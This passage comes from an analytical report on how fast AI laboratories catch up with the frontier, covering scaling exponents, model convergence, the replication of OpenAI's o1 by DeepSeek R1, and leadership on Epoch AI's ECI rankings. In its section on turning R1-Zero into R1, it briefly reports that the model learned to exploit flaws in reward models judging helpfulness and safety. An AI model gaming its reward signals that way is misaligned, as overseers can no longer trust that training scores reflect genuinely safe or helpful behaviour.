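Two smaller findings conflict. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) suggests that diffusion using random words instead of blanks could eventually scale better than autoregression, based on models of up to 570 million parameters. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that diffusion has a higher minimum loss, which no amount of compute would remove. But it used an upper bound on the loss, a practice Wang and colleagues criticise for making diffusion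 look worse than it is.

### Can developers still find a new exponent?

Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that today's language models all share the same scaling exponents. They derive these exponents from three general features: the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, the crowding of many concepts into a limited number of dimensions, and the averaging of errors across layers. Together, these features make the loss above its floor fall in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute. The theory fits published results from several model families, and it implies that changing the details of a design only shifts the curve.

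Chen and colleagues dispute this. They made a transformer deeper partway through training by copying some of its layers. At 10^18 FLOPs, an ordinary transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute to reach the same loss as the deepened one, and at 10^20 it needed 1.55 times as much. They then trained a larger model with eight times the compute of any run used in the fit, and its loss was slightly lower than the curve predicted. They suggest that earlier researchers may have found only shifts because they tuned the new designs badly. When Chen and colleagues trained another of their modified designs with settings tuned for an ordinary transformer, its better exponent disappeared.

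The following table converts these ratios into delays for a developer that has as much compute as its rivals but uses the less efficient design, again assuming growth of 4.1 times a year.

| Less efficient design | More efficient design | Compute ratio | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, extrapolated to 2023 compute | Early transformer | 352 | 50 months |
| Full-text diffusion | Autoregressive transformer | 12.8 | 22 months |
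| Standard transformer | Mixture-of-experts | 7 | 17 months |
| Diffusion in blocks of four | Autoregressive transformer | 3.0 | 9 months |
| Transformer, projected at 7 billion parameters | Hybrid | 1.7 (training text) | 4 months |
| Transformer of fixed depth | Transformer that grows deeper | 1.55 | 4 months |

A new exponent can have a modest effect. On a second set of training text, Chen and colleagues project that their technique's compute advantage will grow from 1.6 times at 10^20 FLOPs to 2.7 times at 10^25. The delay for a developer without the technique would grow from four months to about eight and a half, but compute would take around eight years to grow 100,000-fold.

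### Same loss, different abilities

Loss, like any single overall score, can hide differences between designs' abilities. These differences are large on small artificial tasks. The Olmo Hybrid team tested models on short programs in which variables repeatedly swap values. As the number of swaps grew, the transformer soon failed to track the values, while the recurrent network remained almost perfect. On a second task, looking up one entry in a long list, the transformer was almost perfect, but the recurrent network's accuracy fell to 68 percent at 128 entries. The hybrid did well on both tasks.

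Both failures have mathematical explanations. A summary of fixed size can't hold a list of unlimited length. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't follow an unlimited series of such swaps, if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) found a similar weakness in Mamba-2, a state-space model, which also compresses what it has read into a fixed-size state. Each time the researchers doubled a parameter of the task, Mamba-2 needed four times the width, while a transformer needed a width of only 10 to 24 throughout. No Mamba-2 model succeeded at the hardest setting, but the widest did worse than a narrower one, so training problems were probably part of the cause.

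In full-sized models, the differences are much smaller. After its main training phase, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid was better than the comparable transformer at mathematics and science, but worse at code and general questions. After a further phase of training, it led in every domain the team had used during development, though not on every held-out test, so its uneven profile was mostly temporary. The one lasting difference was on long inputs. At about 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer 70.9 when both were adapted to long texts by the same method.

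Loss can also be misleading when designs are very different. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of model with 1.7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, a diffusion model called Duo beat the autoregressive model on school mathematics problems, even though Duo was worse at predicting text.

### How alike are finished models?

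Similar scores don't show that models work in similar ways. Researchers have looked for deeper similarities in models' internal representations, their mistakes and their answers to open-ended requests.

A representation is the list of numbers into which a model converts an input. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on one shared picture of the world, even if the models have different architectures or learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, describe how Huh and colleagues measured this:

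1. Take 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. Give the pictures to an image model and the captions to a language model.
2. For each picture, find the ten others that the image model represents most similarly. Do the same for its caption in the language model.
3. Count how many of the ten neighbors are the same in both models, and average this share over all items.

With the original 1,024 items, Koepke and colleagues got a score of 0.135, meaning that the models shared between one and two neighbors out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. The models agree on broad categories but disagree on detail. In a small collection, both models may pick the same car as a neighbor because there are few other cars. In a large one, the image model finds cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model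 finds captions about the same make of car.

This result weakens the claim that all models converge, but it is less relevant to rival language models, because agreement between models that learn from the same kind of data stayed stable as the collection grew.

Deeper or wider networks can also get higher similarity scores merely because of their size, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with what random reshuffling produces, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, while agreement about which items are close neighbors remained. The evidence depended on the measure even before this correction. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues had found only a very weak trend with one common measure of overall structure.

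Mistakes are a better test of similarity than correct answers, because any two good models will agree on most correct answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, between models from the same developer and between models with the same base architecture. Goel and colleagues (2025) proposed a related measure that also corrects for accuracy, but includes correct answers and the probability each model gives to each option.

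The link with accuracy suggests that models become more alike as they improve. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that some wrong answers are nearly right, so better models tend to choose them. Two strong models may therefore make the same subtle mistake without either having copied the other.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed its evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The original paper compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, and any two answers to the same request will look similar by that standard. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably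 made answers more varied, and left open whether the hivemind is real.

### Why would models converge?

The similarities that survive these criticisms have at least four possible explanations. Predicting text well may have one best solution, which all good models approach. Developers may train on much the same data or aim at the same benchmarks. They may also copy one another, for example through distillation.

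Forecasts of fast catch-up depend on which explanation is right. If there is a single best solution, followers would eventually find it without access to the leader's models, but copying requires that access.

Theorists disagree about whether the data or the models' design sets the slope of a scaling curve. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives the slope mainly from how common and rare patterns are distributed in the data, so different architectures that learn from the same text should have the same slope. Liu and Gore attribute the slope to the design the models share. The Olmo and diffusion experiments can't settle this, because each used the same data for all its models. A better experiment would also train one architecture on datasets with very different structures and see whether the slope changed.

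Researchers would need other experiments to separate the explanations for similar mistakes. They could train models on collections of text that don't overlap. If the models still made the same mistakes, shared data could not be the main reason. If benchmarks were the reason, models' mistakes should be more alike on popular tests than on new ones that no developer had prepared for. If copying were the reason, a follower's model should share more arbitrary habits with one older model than with other models of equal accuracy, and this similarity should appear only after the older model's release.

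The existing evidence fits a mixture of explanations. Models from the same developer agree with each other more than their accuracy alone would produce, which points to shared data or methods. The poor match between image and language models on detail also suggests that the kind of data matters.

### Have developers explored only one family?

Sceptics can reply that the results agree because researchers have tested only a narrow range of designs. The diffusion models of Wang and colleagues use the same kind of transformer layers as competing autoregressive models. The xLSTM replaces attention but keeps much of the surrounding structure. All of these models learn by predicting missing or upcoming text. Liu and Gore themselves say that nobody knows what other classes of design exist or what exponents they would have.

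The machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun has long held a stronger version of this view. Koepke and colleagues cite the 2022 argument he made with Jacob Browning that learning from language alone cannot produce genuine understanding. If he is right, similar curves among language models are weak evidence about systems that learn in other ways. Evidence from outside language gives the sceptics some support. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites work on networks that predict the forces between atoms, in which building the symmetries of physics into the network changed its scaling exponents.

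A fast-follower forecast only requires a shared curve among the designs that leading developers and their followers use, which are mostly transformers and their close relatives. Even a design with a new scaling exponent might not separate developers for long. The transformer probably brought a new exponent, but its inventors published the design and the rest of the field adopted it.

The forecast would be more likely to fail if one developer found a better exponent and kept it secret. Followers with few chips might then struggle to find it themselves. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such an innovation can look modest, or even harmful, in small experiments, so a laboratory that has only enough chips for small experiments might test the right idea and reject it.

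## Reasoning models in 2024 and 2025: how fast a new training method spread

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The improvement was in training rather than architecture, and OpenAI kept it largely secret from followers. On 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that beat o1-preview on several benchmarks. DeepSeek also published its training method, so the spread of reasoning models from one laboratory to many is unusually well documented.

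### Learning from checkable answers

Developers first train a language model to predict vast amounts of text, a phase called pretraining. To teach the model to reason after that, they used to rely heavily on worked solutions written by people. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems can work without these solutions. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

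Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a bare version of this method, which produced a model called R1-Zero. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick 32 problems with known answers from mathematics, programming, science or logic.
2. Let the model write 16 attempts at each problem, with the reasoning first and the answer last.
3. Reward each attempt for a correct answer and for keeping to the required format. In mathematics, a program compares the answer with the known one. In programming, it runs the model's code on a set of tests.
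4. Compare each attempt's reward, r, with the rewards for the other attempts at the same problem: A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).
5. Adjust the model so that attempts with a positive A become more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely, with a limit on how far it can move at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 follow the format. The rewards for correctness then have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so A is 1.73 for a correct attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one. If all 16 attempts are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time.

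DeepSeek's base model, V3-Base, was good enough for this training to work. Over 10,400 training steps, the share of problems it solved from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had shown it examples of such reasoning. Part of the improvement was a jump after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt.

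This method gave developers a new way to turn computation into capability, alongside larger pretraining runs. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows o1's accuracy on AIME rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. With a single attempt per problem, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent of the problems, o1-preview 44.6 percent and the full version of o1, then unreleased, 74.4 percent. Running an ordinary model more often does not have the same effect. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer out of 64 raised its score only to 13.4 percent.

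### What could followers copy?

OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and that more of this training kept improving results. It published a few full examples of o1-preview's reasoning but showed users only summaries. Its stated reasons included "competitive advantage", user experience, and the wish to monitor reasoning that nobody had trained to look acceptable. In October, three of its researchers explained in a public talk, also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), that the model learns to break problems into steps and correct its errors. Other developers still had to work out which problems to train on, how to reward the model, and whether the method needed a search algorithm or a second model to grade each step.

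| Date | Model | What the developer made public |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | Access, scores, summaries of the reasoning |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | Access, visible reasoning |
| November 2024 | Alibaba QwQ-32B-Preview | Weights |
| December 2024 | Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Access, visible reasoning |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Weights, recipe, failed attempts, later also training costs |
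| 22 January 2025 | Moonshot Kimi k1.5 | Technical report without weights |
| February 2025 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Access, visible reasoning |

Academics joined in as well. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, published a progress report on rebuilding o1 in October.

In mathematics, the first follower took less than 4.3 months to catch up. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview two and a half months after OpenAI released o1-preview, and it solved 50.0 percent of the AIME problems in DeepSeek's comparison, more than o1-preview did. But it scored only 54.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 73.3 percent for o1-preview.

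Other developers could train on the visible reasoning of these early models, but that text did not reveal the method that had produced it. After R1, they could follow a written description of the method, though they still needed a strong base model, a large stock of problems and the software to run the training.

### Turning R1-Zero into R1

R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed English with Chinese and did poorly at general requests. Guo and colleagues therefore went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages:

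1. They fine-tuned the base model on thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, which human annotators and another DeepSeek model had rewritten in a readable style.
2. They repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, added some 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on both.
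4. They ran a final round of reinforcement learning that combined checkable problems with rewards from models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. They used these judges only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model learned to exploit their flaws.

The first stage cut the AIME score from R1-Zero's 77.9 percent to 59.0, and later stages raised it to 79.8. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the score rose from 53.6 to 92.3. On GPQA Diamond, however, R1 scored 71.5, below R1-Zero's 75.8, so making the model more useful in general seems to have reduced its ability in science.

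The table compares R1 with o1-preview and the 17 December 2024 version of o1. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge, and the Codeforces rating measures skill in programming contests.

| Benchmark | o1-preview | R1 | o1, December version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH | 85.5% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,258 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
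| MMLU | 92.3% | 90.8% | 91.8% |

In mathematics and contest programming, R1 scored far above o1-preview and about level with a version of o1 that was less than five weeks older. On the science and knowledge tests, it scored slightly below o1-preview, which implies a lag of at least 4.3 months. Differences of a point or two mean little because the two companies ran their tests separately, and DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI because the model was hard to access from mainland China.

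*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* points out that R1 beat o1 on 5 of the 11 measures that DeepSeek reported for both. Each lead was under three points, but two of the deficits were much larger. R1 scored 30.1 against o1's 47.0 on SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, and 53.3 against 61.7 on Aider, which tests code editing. Reinforcement learning can bring out reasoning, but it teaches a model few new facts, which probably explains why R1 caught up on AIME but not on SimpleQA.

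DeepSeek filtered test questions out of its training data but acknowledges that paraphrased copies may have slipped through, which could have inflated R1's scores. On AIME 2025, which took place after R1's training, R1 solved 11.3 of 15 problems on average and o1 solved 12.0, so memorised questions can't account for much of R1's performance. Four days after R1's release, it was also level with o1 in users' votes on the comparison site Chatbot Arena, after the site corrected for differences in style.

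### What the $294,000 left out

The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek put the cost of training at $294,000, based on 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Of this, $202,000 went to R1-Zero, $10,000 to creating the fine-tuning examples and $82,000 to R1. The two main training runs took about twelve days in total on 512 chips.

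The figure excludes the pretraining of V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It also excludes salaries, trial runs with a smaller model, methods that failed and the purchase of chips. DeepSeek had started out with a stockpile of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, according to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*.

A developer that already had a comparable base model could have added reasoning for roughly $294,000 once it knew the training method, so the cost of computing power was hardly an obstacle for any established laboratory. A newcomer without such a base model could not have built R1 for that amount.

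### Why did followers catch up so quickly?

Several laboratories may already have been working toward the same idea. They may instead have inferred the method from what OpenAI revealed, or trained their models on OpenAI's outputs.

The components of the method were public before o1. Since 2022, researchers had been prompting models to reason step by step and training them on their own successful reasoning. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in early 2024. Anthropic already had its models write thoughts that users could not see, as *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* notes, although OpenAI took the technique much further.

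Moonshot's report also suggests that developers could arrive at the method separately. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), published two days after R1's release, describes a model that scored 77.5 on AIME and 96.2 on MATH, and likewise claims to have matched o1. Two days is too short to copy a training recipe, and Moonshot's differed from DeepSeek's. Moonshot excluded multiple-choice questions because a model can get them right through faulty reasoning, whereas DeepSeek used 22,000 of them. Moonshot also removed any problem whose answer its model could guess within eight tries without reasoning, according to the Chinese translation of the report, *Kimi k1.5技术报告中文版* (2025).

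DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore probably worked independently of each other, but both had been able to study o1-preview since September. No rival released a comparable model before OpenAI did, and at least four did within about four months afterwards. That timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Dated records of large reinforcement learning experiments from before 12 September would be much better evidence of independent discovery.

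OpenAI's announcement resolved the greatest uncertainty, whether the approach would work at scale, but the details were harder to infer. Early in R1's development, DeepSeek tried using a second model to grade each step of the reasoning. It found it difficult to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and expected the model to learn to exploit the grader. DeepSeek also tried a tree search like the one in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, but struggled with the vast number of ways a text can continue. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* observes that other attempts to replicate o1 had also moved away from explicit search. A developer that had copied OpenAI's recipe would not have needed these failed attempts, though DeepSeek doesn't date them, and some may have come before o1.

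Within days of R1's release, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying, telling the *Financial Times* that it had proof DeepSeek had distilled its models, as reported in Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, who had just become Trump's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not deliberately add such text in the final phase of pretraining.

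Those answers may have made V3-Base a better starting point. They can't have included o1's reasoning if DeepSeek is right that the data ended in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out. Outsiders can't rule out that DeepSeek used o1's outputs later in training. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, which made this harder but not impossible, since some academics openly trained models on long solutions they had obtained by prompting o1.

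An experiment by Guo and colleagues shows that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without copying from o1. They applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released in August 2024, before any o1 text existed. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on AIME, far below R1 but well above the 7.9 percent of Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face said he couldn't be certain about R1's training data, but that replications by other laboratories suggest the training method works well enough without OpenAI's outputs.

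The evidence best supports the view that followers worked out the new method from OpenAI's hints and ingredients that were already public. OpenAI's outputs may have helped with the base model, but followers probably did not need them to learn the method. If followers began only after seeing o1-preview, rebuilding the method took them roughly 4.3 months. If they began earlier, the work took longer, and 4.3 months is only the time between the two release dates.

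Copying a reasoning model's outputs became much easier once R1 was available. DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, and the resulting model scored 72.6 percent on AIME. The same base model scored 47.0 percent after more than 10,000 steps of direct reinforcement learning. Developers of small models could now get better results by imitating a model trained with reinforcement learning than by using that method themselves.

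### When will the next method spread as fast?

Reasoning training had a simple recipe, and anyone could see its effect in a public product. Such a method can spread in months, but only to developers with a good enough base model. DeepSeek's early experiments produced no meaningful gains on AIME with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, and large gains only with models of 32 billion or more. Later success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, suggests that the right pretraining can partly make up for a model's small size. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Moonshot could follow OpenAI quickly because they had already built strong base models, which was most of the expensive work.

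Fast, reliable checks mattered too. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. R1 scored 49.2 on SWE-bench Verified, only 7 points more than V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, while it beat V3 by 41 points on AIME. R1 also couldn't use tools such as search engines, but DeepSeek expected to fix this in the next version because it didn't think the necessary training environments were hard to build.

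Followers took longer to match the frontier on long tasks that models do on their own. METR estimated that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people just under an hour. That was roughly the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier. The true lag may have been shorter, because METR has tested few open-weight models and runs them through outside providers, whose faults can lower the scores.

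Artificial Analysis, quoted in a post by the programmer Simon Willison, reports that the same Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 93 percent on another test of tool use, in which the model acts as a customer service agent. This was the highest score Artificial Analysis had measured. Moonshot had therefore learned to train models to use tools, but its success in a narrow setting did not carry over to long tasks of many kinds. Training for those tasks probably requires a wide range of realistic work environments and slow, expensive checks, and a follower can't learn much about either by using a rival's product.

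## US and European laboratories: who caught up and who fell back

Chinese laboratories have had to work around US export controls on advanced chips, so their lag depends on both which chips they can get and how well they build models. Laboratories in the United States and Europe can all buy the same chips, and the American ones also operate under the same federal laws. If developers naturally converge, these US and European laboratories should converge most easily.

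GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI found that 17 models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

Epoch AI counted leading models, not laboratories, though The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the count as the lead changing hands 17 times. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI lost first place only four times, to Anthropic in February and June 2024 and to Google in March and November 2025, and regained it within three months each time. In nearly all the other cases, one OpenAI model overtook another. OpenAI led for about four-fifths of the period. Leads became shorter both because OpenAI released models more often and because its rivals came closer.

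Some of these changes are too small to mean much, because Epoch AI counts any higher score, however small, as a change of leader. Google's brief one-point lead of February 2026 no longer appears in Epoch AI's later table, where its model from that month, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores 0.8 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out two weeks earlier. At the end of June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, and each score had an uncertainty interval more than 11 points wide.

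Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still close together in December 2026. All three had released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But Anthropic had released its model a day before Google, so this change of lead may only reflect the order in which Artificial Analysis published the scores. OpenAI followed a week later with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi called it the latest frontier model, but found that it had become less useful in many ways and mostly kept using an older Anthropic model.

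### Four followers

The table tracks Google, xAI, Meta and the French company Mistral on the ECI. The lags are calculated from Epoch AI's scores and release dates using the next-above rule, which gives the shortest lag.

| Model | Release | ECI | Points behind the leader | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 1.0 Pro | December 2023 | 116.7 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | 135.6 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
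| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.9 | took the lead | none |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.4 | took the lead | none |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| xAI Grok 3 | February 2025 | 139.1 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.1 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| xAI Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 154.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| xAI Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 148.9 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
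| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Meta Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 11.9 | 6.7 |
| Meta Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135.3 | 11.8 | 7.8 |

**Google** started far behind, though the first row exaggerates the gap because the table has no score for the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google's score then rose 9.3 points in the seven weeks between Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced about 15 points a year since April 2024, a pace at which that gain would take more than seven months. Unlike Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a reasoning model, so much of the jump probably came from the new training method. Google led for about three weeks in spring 2025 and again that autumn. By the end of June 2026, it had fallen 6.2 points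 behind. In July, scaling01 judged that Google was already behind Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index and that its trend did not look good. Four months later, Google was competing with Anthropic for first place on the same index.

Among new laboratories, **xAI** came closest to the frontier. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and two years later its Grok 4 was within a point of the leader. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOPs to train Grok 3, about 12 times as much compute as for Grok 2 and 17 times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 had scored slightly higher than Grok 3 four weeks earlier, with about a hundredth of the compute.

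xAI did not stay that close. Grok 4.3 Beta scored more than five points below Grok 4.20, which had come out two months earlier. That may be a measurement error, since the interval for Grok 4.20 runs from 148.8 to 161.3 and its true score may never have been as high as 154. Even so, xAI was about seven points behind the leader at the end of June. In late November, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, described the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. thezvi, in *AI #196*, suggested that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, should probably give up and rent out its computing power. These are two commentators' opinions, but neither treats xAI as a contender for first place.

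**Meta** was one point behind the leader in July 2024 and almost 12 points behind nine months later. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs for Llama 3.1 405B but only 2.2 × 10^24 for Llama 4 Maverick, about a seventeenth as much. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which makes better use of compute, but even the sevenfold advantage that Tian and colleagues measured at Ant Group would make up for less than half of the difference.

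Meta's Llama 4 Maverick lagged partly because its training run was small and partly because it did not reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-V3, released about three months before Llama 4, used slightly more compute and had the same score as Maverick, 133.0. DeepSeek then trained V3 to reason, and the resulting model, R1, scored 6.7 points higher. A similar gain would have brought Maverick to about 140, still five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

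Meta then set up a new laboratory under Alexandr Wang, and a year after Llama 4 it released Muse Spark. In that year, Meta's best score rose by 21.5 points, while the leader's rose by 13. Meta gave up open weights for this model, so its recovery did not bring open-weight models closer to the frontier. According to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, published in July, an updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, might not match the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In November, Meta released Muse Ember, a very cheap model for repetitive tasks, with a larger model doing the planning. Meta is back within a few months of the frontier, but it has not led.

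**Mistral** improved but fell further behind. Its score rose by almost eight points between July 2024 and May 2025, while the leader's rose by 17. Its lag roughly doubled, from 3.5 to 7.8 months, and the score gap more than quadrupled. In 2024, Mistral was still training on a similar scale to the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs, as much as GPT-4 and not much less than its tentative estimate of 2.7 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the leading model. Epoch AI has no estimate for Mistral Medium 3. Mistral's newer Large 4 scored 26.0 on the Artificial Analysis index, less than half of Claude Fable 5.2's score in November. The two scores may come from different versions of the index, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

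### How much can one model change a trend line?

In July 2026, scaling01 fitted trend lines showing Anthropic gaining 25 ECI points a year and OpenAI gaining 14.3. If those rates continued, the common-trajectory hypothesis would be wrong even for laboratories in the same country.

But the estimated score of Mythos Preview accounts for most of that difference, and the starting date also matters. Twelve Claude models in Epoch AI's table set a new best score for Anthropic between February 2024 and June 2026. A straight line through all twelve rises by 14.6 points a year, almost the same as scaling01's figure for OpenAI. A line through only the last eight, starting with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, rises by 17 points a year. Anthropic may well have sped up, but its overall record does not show that it improves faster than OpenAI. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that the two laboratories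 had followed basically the same trajectory.

Other laboratories have even fewer models to fit a line to. Z.ai has five in the table, all released within nine months, and the interval for the oldest is 15 points wide. With so few models, one release can determine whether a laboratory appears to be keeping pace or making little progress. For example, xAI gained 11.7 points a year from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20, but 2.4 points a year from Grok 4 to Grok 4.3 Beta.

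Meta's history shows how badly a trend line can predict later scores. A line drawn in April 2025 from Llama 3.1 405B to Llama 4 Maverick would have risen just under six points a year and put Meta at about 139 by April 2026. Muse Spark scored almost 16 points higher, after Meta had rebuilt its laboratory and changed its approach, which could not have been predicted from the earlier scores.

scaling01 also warns of selection bias. The fastest-growing Chinese laboratories attract attention because their risky bets worked out, and their rates say little about how the next laboratory will do. The same applies to a list of American laboratories drawn up after the event. Slopes describe what a laboratory did over a particular period. They are weak evidence that it has a lasting rate of its own.

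### Models that exist before their release

Laboratories also compete with models that outsiders can't use yet, the best of which make up the internal frontier. Suppose the leader finishes a model, waits d_leader months and releases it, and a follower finishes an equally good one and waits d_follower months. Then

measured lag = true lag + d_follower − d_leader.

A follower therefore looks closer than it is if the leader waits longer, and further behind if it waits longer itself.

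Mythos Preview shows that these delays can even change which laboratory appears to be ahead. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, but its staff had been using it, or possibly an earlier version, since 24 February, according to scaling01. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding software flaws, could use it before its public release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, with an ECI of 161.3, on 23 April. Anthropic's first public model at about that level, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June.

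In public releases, Anthropic reached 161 points almost seven weeks after OpenAI. Anthropic was eight weeks ahead if we use its internal February date for Mythos Preview and accept scaling01's estimate that the model would score 161. Neither comparison is fair. The second compares Anthropic's internal date with OpenAI's public one, although OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 Pro for some time before selling it.

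Release policy explains part of the difference. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview of carrying out a cyberattack, or slightly less so. OpenAI released a version to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests, while Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. Public rankings therefore partly reflect each company's willingness to release its models.

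Delays can be much longer than this. Epoch AI's table dates OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, but puts its release on 16 April 2025. xAI's Grok 4 matched o3's score the following July, 2.8 months after the release and 6.6 months after the announcement. xAI's true lag is probably in between, because OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it. A typical lead on the ECI lasts only seven weeks, so a four-month delay can easily hide which lab was first.

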